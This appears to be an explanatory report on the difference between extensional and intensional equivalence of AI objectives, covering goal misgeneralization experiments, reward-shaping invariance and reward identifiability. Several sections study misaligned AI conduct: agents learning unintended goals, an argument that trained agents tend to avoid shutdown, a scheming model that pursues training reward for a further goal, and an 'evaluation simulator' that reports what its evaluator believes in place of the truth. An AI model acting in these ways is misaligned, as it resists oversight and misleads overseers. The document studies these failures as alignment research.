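# Extensional and Intensional Equivalence of AI Objectives

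## What it means for two objectives to be the same

Two objectives for an AI system are *extensionally equivalent* over a set of situations if they select the same actions in every situation in that set, even if they are worded differently. They are *intensionally equivalent* if they also share a description or a rationale. Logicians and philosophers of language worked out this distinction for words and concepts. It matters for AI because training can determine what a system does across many examples without determining what the system is aiming at.

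A video game gives a simple case. In CoinRun, a platform game that researchers use to test learning agents, the agent starts at the left of a level, has to get past monsters and lava, and earns a reward only when it reaches a coin. Suppose that in every training level the coin lies at the far right-hand end. "Reach the coin" and "reach the right-hand end" then select the same moves, and an observer who watched every level could not tell which of the two the agent was pursuing. The phrases still mean different things, and they call for different moves as soon as somebody puts the coin elsewhere. (When Langosco, Koch and colleagues did so in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), their agent generally ignored the coin and carried on to the end of the level.)

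Agents of this kind learn by reinforcement. A reward function assigns a number to what the agent does in each state of the game. In this game, the reward is 1 when the agent first gets the coin and 0 otherwise. A policy is the rule the agent uses to pick its actions, and training adjusts the policy to increase the reward. The training distribution is the range of situations the agent meets in training and how often each one occurs.

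Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023), in *CoinRun*, state the example in these terms. Let R be the reward for getting the coin, R′ a reward for getting to the right-hand end, and E the set of training levels. On E the two functions always return the same number, so a policy that maximises one of them maximises the other:

π(R, E) = π(R′, E)

where π(R, E) stands for the policy that earns the most R, on average, over the levels in E. On a second set of levels, E′, with the coin in random places, the equality fails. Extensional equivalence does not even require that the numbers match. Langosco and colleagues' version of the game pays 10 for the coin where Armstrong and colleagues' pays 1, and this makes no difference to which moves are best.

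The word "objective" can mean what people train a system towards or what the trained system pursues. Langosco and colleagues call the first the intended objective and the second the behavioural objective. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano warns against equating them in *Clarifying “AI Alignment”* (2018). He points out that optimisation for reproductive fitness produced humans, but it would be wrong to say that humans have an incentive to maximise reproductive fitness.

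### Sense, reference and intension

The German logician Gottlob Frege opened an 1892 paper with a puzzle about equality, recounted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intensional Logic*. Somebody might learn a good deal from "the morning star is the evening star" but nothing from "the morning star is the morning star". Yet "the morning star" and "the evening star" both stand for the planet Venus, so if the meaning of a phrase were just the thing it stands for, the two sentences would express the same fact, that Venus is identical with itself.

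Frege held that an expression has a *reference*, the thing it picks out, and a *sense*, which contains the way the expression presents that thing. "The morning star" presents Venus as a body that people last see in the morning before the sun obscures it, and "the evening star" presents it as one that they first see in the evening once the sun no longer does. Frege distinguished sense from "ideas", his word for private mental pictures and whatever else varies from one person's mind to the next, and he set ideas aside.

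We can test whether an expression's sense matters in a sentence by replacing it with another expression that has the same reference. "The morning star is seen in the sky near sunrise" stays true if "Venus" replaces "the morning star". "George knows that the morning star is seen in the sky near sunrise" may become false, because George may not know that the morning star is Venus. Philosophers call a context extensional if such a replacement never changes whether the sentence is true, and intensional if it can.

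The same distinction applies to reports about a trained agent. If the agent moved to the coin in a training level where the coin was at the right-hand end, then it also moved to the right-hand end. But if the agent was pursuing the coin, it does not follow that it was pursuing the right-hand end, just as George can know about the morning star without knowing that it is Venus. This stretches Frege's idea, which was about signs, because a network that plays CoinRun from pixels has no phrase for its target.

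Rudolf Carnap gave the distinction a more mathematical form in *Meaning and Necessity* (1947). He defined a "state-description" as a set that contains, for every basic sentence of a language, either the sentence or its negation. Each state-description gives a complete account of one way things might be, and one of them describes the way things are. In each state-description, the *extension* of a name is an individual, the extension of a predicate is a class of things, and the extension of a sentence is truth or falsity. Two expressions have the same *intension* if their extensions match in every state-description. "Human" and "featherless biped" apply to the same beings as things stand, but they apply to different beings in some other state-descriptions, so their intensions differ.

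The philosopher David Lewis later described Carnap's plan as treating intensions as "extension-determining functions", which take a possible situation and return an extension. Most later work on the subject adopted this view. Carnap himself was less committed to it, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Rudolf Carnap* notes that he allowed intensions to be identified with these functions where it was useful but didn't insist on it.

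In the coin example, the two objectives can be represented as functions, where c(w) is the coin's location in level w and r(w) is the location of the right-hand end. In every training level c(w) = r(w), but in some possible levels c(w) ≠ r(w), so c and r are different functions that agree on the training levels. This is why it means little to call two objectives extensionally equivalent without naming a set of situations. The coin objective and the right-hand-end objective are equivalent over the training levels but not over all possible levels.

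Frege's senses are finer than Carnap's intensions. No possible triangle has equal sides and unequal angles, or the reverse, so "equilateral triangle" and "equiangular triangle" determine the same function and therefore have the same intension in Carnap's sense. But a person may find it trivial that an equilateral triangle is equilateral and not trivial that it is equiangular, so the two predicates have different senses by Frege's test. Similarly, the principle of mathematical induction and the well-ordering principle (every non-empty set of natural numbers has a least member) are equivalent, but a student may know one without knowing the other.

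Carnap saw this limit in his own method. He classed sentences such as "John believes that it is raining now" as neither extensional nor intensional, and analysed them using a stricter requirement that also compares how two expressions are built from their parts. Philosophers now call a concept "hyperintensional" if it distinguishes between necessarily equivalent contents, as defined in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hyperintensionality* (2021).

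For AI objectives, this report uses "intensional" in the Fregean sense, which is finer than Carnap's. Two objectives are *necessarily equivalent* if they select the same things in every possible situation, and they then match in Carnap's sense. They may still differ intensionally. For example, the objective of drawing triangles with equal sides differs intensionally from the objective of drawing triangles with equal angles, even though the same triangles satisfy both.

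### Description and rationale

In this broad use of "intensional", objectives can differ intensionally in two ways. Two systems may represent a target under different descriptions, or they may have different rationales for pursuing it, for instance if one pursues it for its own sake and the other as a means to something else. Objectives can share a description but not a rationale, or a rationale but not a description, so a claim of intensional equivalence has to state which is the same.

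Christiano defines an AI as aligned with an operator, H, if it is trying to do what H wants it to do, and he specifies that he means this *de dicto* rather than *de re*. On a de dicto reading, the AI's aim is to do "what H wants" under that description. On a de re reading, its aim is whatever those words pick out. In his example, an assistant believes H likes apples and goes to the store to buy some, but H prefers oranges. Christiano counts the assistant as aligned because it is trying to do what H wants, even though it is mistaken about what that is.

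A second assistant might simply have buying apples as its objective. As long as H likes apples and both assistants know it, both buy apples. If they learn that H now prefers oranges, only the first changes what it buys. Christiano concedes that the de re reading would also be defensible. He likes it less because it would count every mistake about H's tastes as a failure of alignment, and he thinks those mistakes are less urgent and call for different techniques.

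Keys and Chests, a second game that Langosco and colleagues adapted, illustrates a difference in rationale. The agent moves through a maze, picking up any key it comes across and using one to open each chest it reaches. It earns a reward for each chest it opens but none for collecting keys. The training mazes had twice as many chests as keys, so nearly any key was worth fetching, and an agent that collected keys in order to open chests would have behaved much like one that collected keys for their own sake. Both would have sought the same objects under the same description, but for different reasons.

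The researchers then reversed the proportions, with twice as many keys as chests. An agent that valued keys only as a means of opening chests would stop collecting them once it had enough. Theirs made a detour to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although half of the keys were useless to it and the detour would reduce its time-discounted return (a total in which later rewards count for less). Occasionally it even spent the rest of the episode trying to reach the pictures of keys in its inventory display. Langosco and colleagues conclude that it had learned to collect as many keys as possible while sometimes visiting chests. They acknowledge that other objectives might explain the behaviour in their experiments equally well, but a purely instrumental interest in keys is hard to reconcile with what the agent did.

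The two kinds of difference are not always easy to separate. The assistant that buys apples because H wants them has a different description of its task from the one that just buys apples, and it also has a reason for buying them that the other lacks. Both kinds appear again in an example from the philosopher Joe Carlsmith's *Scheming AIs* (2023), in which training rewards a model for getting gold coins. The model might end up with a direct representation of gold coins as its goal, or with a pointer to the item "gold coins" in its model of the world, a distinction Carlsmith takes from the alignment researcher Evan Hubinger. Or it might have a goal that extends beyond the training episode, and collect coins because a good score in training serves that goal.

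A model with the further goal has a different rationale for collecting coins, which is easy to understand. The direct representation and the pointer differ at most in how they are described, and Carlsmith is not sure they differ even in that. He writes that when he values pleasure, he also values the thing in his world model called pleasure, whatever it is, and he does not see what the alternative would be. His doubt is reasonable. In the apples example, one can at least name a piece of news that would affect one assistant but not the other. Anyone who claims that two systems represent a target differently should be able to offer something comparable, or evidence about what goes on inside them.

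### Training as definition by example

Comparing how people define concepts helps explain how a system could come to have the wrong description. The AI researcher Stuart Armstrong distinguishes three kinds of definition that are relevant to machine learning. An extensional definition lists the members of a set, as a list of countries can define the membership of the European Union. An intensional definition states a condition in terms of other concepts, such as "bachelors are unmarried males". An ostensive definition consists of pointing at examples, from which the learner has to generalise. Children largely learn what a dog is in this way.

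Training an agent is most like pointing to examples. CoinRun's programmers wrote a condition into the code, which rewards the agent when it gets the coin and at no other time, but the agent doesn't see that condition. It receives only rewards and non-rewards in particular situations, and its policy has to generalize from these to new levels. More examples don't help identify the target if they all share the same coincidence. Armstrong and colleagues trained an agent on 100,000 generated levels with the coin always on the right, so the levels gave no evidence about whether the target was the coin or the right-hand end.

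When an adult points at a dog, a child also learns that the adult doesn't mean the lamp post next to it. Unrewarded moves provide similar negative examples in training. But in these levels the coin is at the end, so any place without the coin is also short of the end. The negative examples therefore fit both objectives, getting the coin and reaching the end, as well as the positive ones do.

Armstrong gives the example of a person who has only ever seen dogs that are small and black, and has seen no other black things of that size. In that person's surroundings, "small and black" would correctly separate dogs from everything else, but elsewhere it would include black rocks and exclude white poodles. Armstrong calls such a rule a "distinction", meaning that it separates members from non-members within one environment but does not define the concept. "Featherless biped" was a distinction that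 worked for Plato in Athens until, so the story goes, Diogenes produced a plucked chicken. According to Armstrong, neural networks typically learn a distinction that fits their training environment and then extend it to environments where it gives badly wrong results.

The comparison with human learners is imperfect, as Armstrong recognises. Somebody who sees a dog for the first time already knows that animals move, persist through time and look different from behind, and uses that knowledge to interpret new examples. A network without such prior knowledge can learn only from the training levels. So when several rules fit the examples, which one a learner picks up depends on the learner as well as the examples.

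Suppose an agent is trained to reach a coin that is always at the right-hand end of the level, and it learns to go to the right-hand end instead. Its rewards can't correct this, because both objectives earn the same reward in training. The difference may never show if the coin is also on the right in every later level, but it shows at once if the coin is moved. Similarly, if an agent trained to open chests learns to collect keys instead, the difference shows when there are more keys than it needs. When does a difference in an objective's description or rationale change what a system will do?

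## Objectives that training cannot tell apart

The coin and the right-hand end are only two of the objectives that fit CoinRun's training levels. Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, define the whole collection. They divide the states of an environment into S_train, the states that the agent visits in training, and S_ood, all the others ("ood" is short for "out of distribution"). A candidate objective is a reward function θ, which assigns a number to every state, including states the agent has never visited. If a(s) is the action that the trained agent takes in state s, the *training-compatible goal set* is

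G_T = {θ : for every s in S_train, a(s) has the highest expected reward in s according to θ}

G_T contains every reward function under which the agent's actions in training are optimal. In CoinRun, S_train includes only states with the coin at the end of the level. Reward functions that reward collecting the coin and those that reward reaching the end are therefore both in G_T, and they differ only on states in S_ood.

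The definition is based on the agent's behavior, so the training reward matters only through its effect on the agent. Krakovna and Kramar assume that training succeeds, which guarantees that the training reward is in the set. If an agent still made mistakes at the end of training, its training reward could be missing from the set.

Some differences between the reward functions in the set are harmless. Doubling every reward, for example, gives a different function but changes no decision. In work on inferring rewards from behaviour, Amin and Singh called this "representational" ambiguity. They distinguished it from "experimental" ambiguity, in which two reward functions fit the observed behaviour but make different behaviour optimal in some other situation. Langosco and colleagues borrow this distinction.

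### Counting the objectives that fit

Suppose we describe the outcome of a CoinRun level by three yes/no features: whether the agent got the coin, whether it reached the right-hand end, and whether it received a reward signal. There are 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 kinds of outcome. If we treat an objective as a rule that classes each kind as a success or a failure, there are 2⁸ = 256 possible objectives.

Now suppose training contains only outcomes with all three features, which count as successes, and outcomes with none of them, which count as failures. An objective could count each of the other six kinds as a success or a failure, so 2⁶ = 64 of the 256 objectives fit the training data. The table gives four of the 64.

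| Coin | End | Signal | In training | "Get the coin" | "Reach the end" | "Get the signal" | "Get at least two of the three" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | yes | success | success | success | success | success |
| yes | yes | no | never occurs | success | success | failure | success |
| yes | no | yes | never occurs | success | failure | success | success |
| yes | no | no | never occurs | success | failure | failure | failure |
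| no | yes | yes | never occurs | failure | success | success | success |
| no | yes | no | never occurs | failure | success | failure | failure |
| no | no | yes | never occurs | failure | failure | success | failure |
| no | no | no | failure | failure | failure | failure | failure |

Most of the other 60 rules are too odd to have a short name. One of them accepts all three features together, or the coin by itself, and nothing else. A network may be very unlikely to learn that rule, but the reason would have to be how the network learns, because the training outcomes don't exclude the rule.

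Each further kind of outcome that training settles halves the number of remaining objectives, from 64 to 32, then 16, and so on down to 1. Moving the coin away from the end can settle two kinds, because the agent sometimes gets the coin and the signal without reaching the end (a success) and sometimes reaches the end without getting either (a failure). That leaves 16 objectives, which include "get the coin", "get the signal" and "get at least two of the three", but no longer "reach the end".

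More levels of this sort would not separate the coin from the signal, because the game gives the signal exactly when the agent gets the coin. Separating them would take levels that give the signal without the coin or withhold it when the agent gets the coin. But if the signal is the only feedback, training treats every outcome that includes it as a success and so can never eliminate "get the signal". Those levels would therefore eliminate only "get the coin".

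The number of objectives that fit also grows quickly with the number of features. With k features and m settled kinds of outcome, 2^(2^k − m) objectives fit. Adding a fourth feature, such as whether a monster is on the screen, raises the total number of objectives from 256 to 65,536, and if training still settles only two kinds of outcome, 16,384 of these fit. These figures count only extensions over the possible outcomes, so two objectives with the same column in the table count as one, even if their descriptions differ. For example, an agent that pursues the coin for its own sake can have the same column as one that pursues it as a means to something else.

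Many objectives involve degrees as well. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, describe an assistant that learns to book flights from two choices that its user, Alice, made in the past. It scores a flight by giving a weight to its cost (c), its number of stops (s) and whether it flies at night (n), and it searches for weights that reproduce what Alice did. Both times she took the only non-stop flight on offer. Her choices impose just three constraints:

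3c ≥ s,  n ≥ c + s,  c + n ≥ s

Alice's real weights are −1 for cost, −5 for stops and −3 for night flights, and they satisfy all three. So do 1, −5 and 2, which describe someone who hates stops but enjoys paying more and flying at night. A strong enough dislike of stops explains both choices, so the examples barely constrain the other two weights. An assistant that found the second set could book the flight Alice would like least.

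Krakovna and Kramar use the training-compatible goal set to predict whether an agent in an unfamiliar state will shut down or carry on. For any reward function in the set that makes shutting down the best choice, they swap the reward for shutdown with the reward for another unvisited state to which the agent could keep returning. The agent can collect the shutdown reward only once but the other repeatedly, so after the swap it does better to carry on, as long as it doesn't discount later rewards too heavily. If n states allow such a swap, every goal that favours shutdown has n counterparts that favour avoiding it, so at least n/(n + 1) of the goals favour avoiding it, or 80% when n is four.

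The argument requires the swapped function to stay in the set. It will if the agent cannot reach the unvisited states from its training states, as in CoinRun, where no move turns a level with the coin at the end into one with the coin in the middle. If the agent can reach them, a large new reward next to a training state could make its action in that training state a mistake. To treat the fraction as a probability, Krakovna and Kramar also have to assume that training picks a goal uniformly at random from the set. Learning algorithms favour some objectives in the set over others, as a later section explains, so the fraction is better evidence of how much training leaves undetermined than of what a given agent will do.

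### Early demonstrations in games

Langosco and colleagues' experiments with small networks and arcade games were early demonstrations that an agent can learn behaviour that fits an unintended objective. In CoinRun, the researchers varied the share of training levels that had the coin in a random place. Placing it randomly in just 2% of levels greatly reduced how often the agent ran past the coin in testing, and increasing the share reduced it further.

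An agent that is only trying to reach the end will sometimes hit the coin by accident, so the researchers estimated how often an agent would miss the coin if it were invisible. Even the agent that had always trained with the coin at the end missed it less often than this estimate, which suggests that the coin had some influence on the agent. Shah and colleagues repeated the experiment with a different learning algorithm and found almost no difference between visible and invisible coins. In their version, placing the training coins at random within the last fifth of the level was enough for the agent to cope with coins anywhere in the level.

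"Reach the right-hand end" is also ambiguous, since it could mean moving right or getting to the end wall. Langosco and colleagues separated these objectives by making the wall permeable. The agent reached the wall 114 times and walked through it every time. Their training method has two parts, an "actor" that chooses moves and a "critic" that estimates future reward. Across 950 images from the game, the critic's estimates were much higher at the end of a level than elsewhere, and the presence of the coin made no discernible difference. In a typical episode with the permeable wall, the estimate peaked just before the agent passed through. The critic's estimates therefore fitted the objective of being at the wall, although the actor behaved as if the objective was to move right.

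The same problem can arise when location is irrelevant. The researchers trained another agent to find a yellow diagonal line placed at random in a maze, then gave it a choice between a yellow gem and a red diagonal line. It went to the gem in 89% of 102 trials, not counting those in which it had to cross the line on the way. The goals "find the yellow thing" and "find the line" had fitted the training equally well.

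In Keys and Chests, by contrast, the unintended objective never fit the training reward perfectly. An agent whose only objective was to collect keys would have no reason to open a chest, and only opening chests earned a reward. But training had half as many keys as chests, so an agent that collected keys and sometimes visited chests did well. Langosco and colleagues suggest that the agent may have learned to value keys partly because it picked them up more often than it opened chests.

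Shah and colleagues found a similar case in a game where the agent earns a point for each apple and loses one whenever a monster catches it. It can also pick up shields, which earn nothing but destroy a monster on contact. The researchers trained one agent on 25-step episodes, during which monsters were almost always around, and tested it on 200-step episodes. Once it had destroyed the monsters, it kept collecting shields and so collected fewer apples. An agent trained on 100-step episodes behaved almost exactly like one trained on 200-step episodes. The short episodes contained the information needed to tell the objectives apart, since apples earned points and shields never did, but an agent that overvalued shields lost little reward. Training can therefore produce some objectives that the training-compatible goal set leaves out, because that set requires the agent's training actions to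 be exactly optimal.

### Goal misgeneralization, and whether the agents had goals

Researchers call this kind of failure *goal misgeneralization*. Shah and colleagues call a system "capable" of a task in some setting if it would need only a little tuning to do the task well there, compared with learning it from scratch. They call its behaviour "consistent with a goal" if it does the corresponding task well without any tuning. By their definition, goal misgeneralization occurs when a system in a new setting is capable of the intended task, but its behaviour there is consistent with some other goal and not with the intended one. An agent that gets stuck or moves at random has also failed to generalise, but this is not goal misgeneralization.

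By this definition, language models can misgeneralize without reinforcement learning. Shah and colleagues gave Gopher, a language model with 280 billion parameters, ten worked examples in which it asked a user for the values of two unknowns before evaluating an expression. Gopher handled expressions with one or three unknowns, but when asked to evaluate 6 + 2, it replied "What's 6?" before giving the answer. The ten examples fit both "ask for what you don't know" and "ask at least one question first".

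The definition doesn't require the system to represent a goal internally, and Hadshar (2023), in *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI*, objects that the examples do not show that any system learned one. Researchers had observed how these systems behaved but could not establish what goal, if any, produced that behavior. She cites an interview with Krakovna, an author of two of the works discussed here, who said of such a system, "Maybe it's just following the wrong heuristic or something." Hadshar adds that all the examples she found were demonstrations rather than failures of deployed systems, and that some relied on very crude differences between training and testing.

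The objection is sound but limited. Langosco and colleagues did look beyond behaviour by reading the critic's estimates, but the critic and the actor pointed to different objectives, which makes it harder to say that the agent had a particular goal. They also proposed a test of goal-directedness, which compares how probable a path would be if an agent pursuing some reward produced it with how probable it would be if a "device" following a fixed rule did. The test classified simulated paths correctly in a small grid world, but they concede that the calculation quickly becomes intractable in larger environments.

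How much this objection matters depends on what the examples are used for. It is serious for Krakovna and Kramar's shutdown result, which assumes that the agent learns a goal and pursues it in states far from those in training. It matters less for predicting that an agent will run past a coin, because a heuristic of moving right would produce the same behaviour as a goal of moving right. Hadshar herself allows that the distinction may be misplaced if capable systems behave as though they had the wrong goal.

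Later theoretical work has not settled the question. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) still defines goal misgeneralization by behaviour. The agent performs optimally on the training objective during training, but in new conditions it performs optimally on some other objective and very badly on the original one. The paper draws on a theorem by Richens and Everitt, who showed that an agent able to adapt optimally to a wide enough range of changes must have learned the causal structure of its environment. This is a reason to think very capable agents have a model of the world, but the theorem takes the agent's objective as given, so it doesn't show what that objective is. Friedl and colleagues prove that good feedback can leave the wrong objective in place, and their proof does not depend on evidence about goals inside the system.

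### The honest reporter and the evaluation simulator

Friedl and colleagues study how to train an AI system to report what it knows about things its developers cannot observe, a problem that Christiano, Cotra and Xu posed in 2021. They represent the problem with a *causal influence diagram*, a graph of variables joined by arrows. Circles stand for facts about the environment, squares for the agent's decisions and diamonds for the utility that training rewards. An arrow from a variable to a decision means that the agent knows the variable's value when it decides, and the other arrows stand for causal influence.

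In their example, an agent answers questions about the weather using reports of temperature, rainfall and wind. Sunshine affects these measurements, and the agent bases its answer on them, so arrows run from sunshine to each measurement and from each measurement to the answer. No arrow runs from sunshine to the utility, because the developers have no record of whether the sun shone and so cannot use it to grade an answer.

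The diagram can also represent changed conditions. Suppose the agent learns that the wind gauge has jammed and always shows "no wind". If its answers must match the actual wind, its best policy is now to ignore the gauge and infer the wind from the other measurements. An agent is *robustly capable* if, after any possible change of this kind, it switches to a policy with the highest expected utility under the new conditions. It is robustly capable on a set S if it does so for every condition in S. No real system is fully robustly capable. An answer is *honest* if it gives the value that the agent considers most probable, even if that value is wrong.

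An agent labels computer code as correct or incorrect, and a human engineer who makes no mistakes on the training examples checks its labels. An honest agent gives the label it believes, while an *evaluation simulator* gives the label it expects the engineer to believe. Both receive full reward in training. As in the earlier count, an answer has two features, being true and being believed by the engineer, so there are four kinds of answer and 16 ways to reward them. Perfect feedback determines the reward only for answers with both features and answers with neither, so four rules still fit. They reward answers that are true, answers that the engineer believes, answers that are both, or answers that are at least one of the two.

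The general proof has three steps. Let U be the utility that rewards true answers and Ũ the utility that rewards answers matching the evaluator's judgment.

1. If the evaluator is always right on the training conditions S, then U and Ũ have exactly the same optimal policies there.
2. Take an agent that is optimal for Ũ under all conditions. By the first step, it is also optimal for U on S, so it counts as robustly capable in training.
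3. Under some condition outside S the evaluator is wrong. There the agent gives the evaluator's answer instead of the true one, even though it may have an accurate model of the world and know better.

If the training method might produce any agent that is robustly capable on S, it might produce this one. In the first step, Friedl and colleagues require more than membership of a training-compatible goal set. The two objectives must have the same optimal policies in training. A reward function that gave every outcome the same score would fit any agent's training behaviour, because every action would be optimal (if ties count), but it would not have the same optimal policies as U.

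The result depends on several assumptions. The training objective has to follow the evaluator's best guess, and the evaluator has to be right throughout training but wrong somewhere else. The agent and the developers have to divide the world into the same variables, so that a question means the same thing to both. Most importantly, the training method must be *indifferent* between robustly capable agents, meaning that, for all the developers know, it could output any of them. A method that reliably favoured honest agents, or that selected agents by inspecting their internals, would not be indifferent. The theorem therefore shows that developers have no guarantee of honesty under these assumptions, but it does not give the probability that a simulator will emerge. The abstract claims that no training strategy based only on behaviour can be certain to produce an honest agent, but this holds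 only for indifferent strategies.

In CoinRun, adding a few levels with the coin elsewhere made a large difference. Adding situations that separate honesty from simulation would instead reward simulation, because in those situations the evaluator gets the answer wrong and rewards the wrong answer. "Get the signal" had the same advantage in the three-feature example. Friedl and colleagues prove that if the evaluator makes mistakes that the agent can learn to predict, every robustly capable agent is a simulator. Their result holds for almost all diagrams in which the agent's answer affects only its score and the best policy depends on the conditions.

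Programmers can move a coin and still know where it is, but developers who want to use harder questions in training first need a way to check the answers. Sometimes they can get one. Astronomers, for example, could only infer Neptune's existence from irregularities in Uranus's orbit until Johann Galle found the planet with a telescope in 1846. Friedl and colleagues think it unlikely that developers will ever be able to observe every fact they want to ask about.

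## Degrees of sameness and the situations that separate them

The strength of a claim that two objectives "come to the same thing" depends on which situations it covers. The table lists four degrees of sameness, from weakest to strongest. Each of the first three examples meets the standard in its own row but fails the one in the row below.

| What the two objectives share | Example | What could show that they fall short |
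|---|---|---|
| The same choices in training | "Reach the coin" and "reach the right-hand end", if somebody moves the coin after training | The training record |
| The same choices in every situation the system will actually meet | The same two objectives, if nobody ever moves the coin | The system's behaviour in use |
| The same choices in every possible situation | "Draw triangles with equal sides" and "draw triangles with equal angles" | A staged or simulated situation |
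| The same description or rationale as well | The objectives of two identical copies of a trained network | The system's mistakes, what it does when a plan fails, its internal states |

Nobody can list in advance the situations that a system will meet. They depend on how the world changes and partly on the system's own actions. A tester can also add one by staging a level with the coin in the middle. The second row therefore has to mean situations in ordinary use. To learn more than ordinary use would show, a developer has to look for situations outside it.

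The third row needs a qualification. An objective scores outcomes, so a system has to work out which actions lead to which outcomes. A system that makes no mistakes about this will act the same way on two necessarily equivalent objectives, but one with gaps in its knowledge may not. For example, it might use a ruler to draw triangles with equal sides and a protractor to draw triangles with equal angles. If the ruler is faulty, only the drawings made with it go wrong. The description of an objective can therefore affect behaviour even when every possible triangle that fits one description also fits the other.

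### Rewards that differ without changing a choice

The simplest way to change a reward function without changing any choice is positive rescaling, which multiplies every reward by the same positive number, such as two.

Doubling all the rewards doesn't change the choices of an agent that always takes the best action. Researchers often model less reliable agents as *Boltzmann-rational*, which means that the odds of taking one action over another grow exponentially with the difference in their values. If one of two actions is worth 1 point more than the other, such an agent takes the better action 73% of the time at a standard level of randomness. Doubling the rewards widens the gap to 2 points, and the agent then takes the better action 88% of the time. Rescaling therefore changes this agent's behaviour, but an observer who didn't know how random the agent was could explain the change equally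 well by a drop in randomness.

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, analysed a less obvious change, *potential-based shaping*. A programmer assigns each state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, and adjusts the reward for every move by the change in potential:

R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Here R is the original reward for taking action a in state s and arriving in state s′, and R′ is the new one. The discount factor γ shrinks a reward for each step of delay, unless γ = 1.

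Klassen's (2016) course slides on this work, *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, give an example without discounting. A bicycle starts at the first of four positions in a row, and the goal lies beyond the fourth. Each move between neighbouring positions loses 1 point, and the final move to the goal earns 100. To help the agent learn which way to go, a programmer might add 3 points for every move forward between positions. But a forward move then earns 2 points while a backward move loses only 1, so the agent gains a point each time it goes back and repeats a step. It scores highest by doing this forever and never reaching the goal.

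Potentials repair this. If the four positions have potentials of 0, 3, 6 and 9, and the goal also has 9, then a move forward gains 3 points and a move back loses 3. The totals for three routes are:

| Route to the goal | Original reward | Bonus for moving forward | Potential-based shaping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight there | 97 | 106 | 106 |
| Going back one position once | 95 | 107 | 104 |
| Going back one position twice | 93 | 108 | 102 |

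The simple bonus makes the worst route the best. Potentials add exactly 9 points to every route's score, so the order stays the same. The 9 points are the goal's potential minus the starting position's. The potentials of the states in between cancel, because the agent loses on leaving a state whatever potential it gained on entering it.

Programmers have made this mistake in practice. Klassen quotes a 1998 paper by Randløv and Alstrøm, who rewarded an agent for driving a bicycle towards a goal but did not punish it for driving away. The agent drove in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point.

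The cancellation also works with discounting, provided that the potential of any final state is zero. Shaping then changes the value of every action available in a given state by the same amount, so it preserves both the order of the actions and the differences between their values. Even a Boltzmann-rational agent, whose mistakes depend on those differences, therefore behaves identically under the original and the shaped reward.

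Ng and colleagues also proved a converse, that any change to the rewards other than positive rescaling and potential-based shaping may alter the best policy unless one assumes more about the environment. These two changes therefore come closest to sameness in every situation, because they leave the best policy unchanged however the agent's actions affect the world. But the shaping formula includes the discount factor γ, so two rewards that differ by shaping at one discount factor can favour different policies if the agent starts to discount at another.

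The choices of the shaped bicycle and the original one don't support the claim that the first values progress and the second values only arrival. Their learning histories might seem to offer better evidence, since programmers use shaping to speed up learning. Klassen points out that if each state's potential equals the most reward the agent could get from there, the best attainable value of every state under the new reward is zero, which makes learning easy.

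But Wiewiora's *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* shows that learning can be ambiguous as well. Many agents learn by revising estimates of how much future reward each action will bring. An agent that receives shaping rewards makes the same revisions throughout learning as one that receives only the original rewards but whose initial estimates already include the potentials. Under a broad class of rules for choosing actions, the two agents' behaviour is indistinguishable. Fast learning might therefore result from a different reward or only from different initial estimates.

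A version of this problem arises with language models, whose developers often train a reward model on people's choices between two answers to the same prompt. In the standard model of such choices, the probability that a person prefers one answer depends only on the difference between the two answers' rewards. *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* (2025) proves that adding to the reward any amount that depends only on the prompt changes neither the preferences nor the best policy. For example, if a reward function gave 20 extra points to every answer to a medical question, comparing answers to the same question would not reveal it.

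This equivalence is narrower than the one from potential-based shaping, because it assumes a fixed prompt. In a long conversation, a system's answers influence what the user asks next. A system that pursued total reward over the whole conversation would have a reason to steer the user towards medical questions.

### What behaviour reveals about a reward

*Inverse reinforcement learning* means trying to work out an agent's reward function from its behaviour. In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) asked what would remain uncertain about the reward function even with unlimited data. They modelled environments with a finite number of states and actions, and assumed the observer knows how the agent turns rewards into choices.

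If the agent always acts optimally, its policy shows which actions are best in each state but not by how much, so any reward function with the same best actions in every state fits the policy. A Boltzmann-rational agent's policy reveals more, because the frequency of its mistakes shows how much worse the other actions are. This policy identifies the reward except for potential-based shaping and a change that Skalse and colleagues call *S′-redistribution*, which moves reward between the possible results of an action while keeping the action's average reward the same.

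Reward functions that differ only by S′-redistribution can produce the same behavior until the odds change. Suppose an agent can take 4 points for certain or make a bet that it wins half the time. One reward function gives 10 points for winning and nothing for losing, a second gives 5 either way, and a third gives nothing for winning and 10 for losing. The bet is worth 5 points on average under all three, so all three agents bet, and no amount of observation at these odds can show whether an agent wants to win or to lose. If the chance of winning falls to 20%, the bet is worth 2, 5 and 8 points respectively, and only the agent that wants to win declines it.

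Skalse and colleagues prove a general version of this. Their result applies to any method that infers rewards from data that S′-redistribution leaves unchanged, when some actions in the new environment have different probabilities of leading to each next state. For any choice of average rewards for those actions, some reward function fits all the old data and gives exactly those averages in the new environment. The argument requires that rewards can depend on where an action leads, because S′-redistribution is impossible if they depend only on the state and the action.

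Watching an agent is also less informative than knowing its whole policy. An optimal agent may never visit some of the states it could reach, so its behaviour provides almost no information about the rewards there. The rewards for leaving its usual path only have to be low enough to offset any higher rewards beyond it, so that leaving is no better than staying. Krakovna and Kramar used much the same freedom to swap rewards between unvisited states in the training-compatible goal set.

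Other kinds of data narrow down the reward further. If a judge compares short stretches of behaviour and makes mistakes with Boltzmann probabilities, an unlimited number of comparisons identifies the reward of every move that can occur. Perfect comparisons would identify less, because they reveal only which stretch is better, whereas the judge's error rate also reveals by how much. The result depends heavily on this pattern of mistakes, which real judges are unlikely to follow exactly. Combining behaviour from several environments also helps, for the reason the gamble illustrates.

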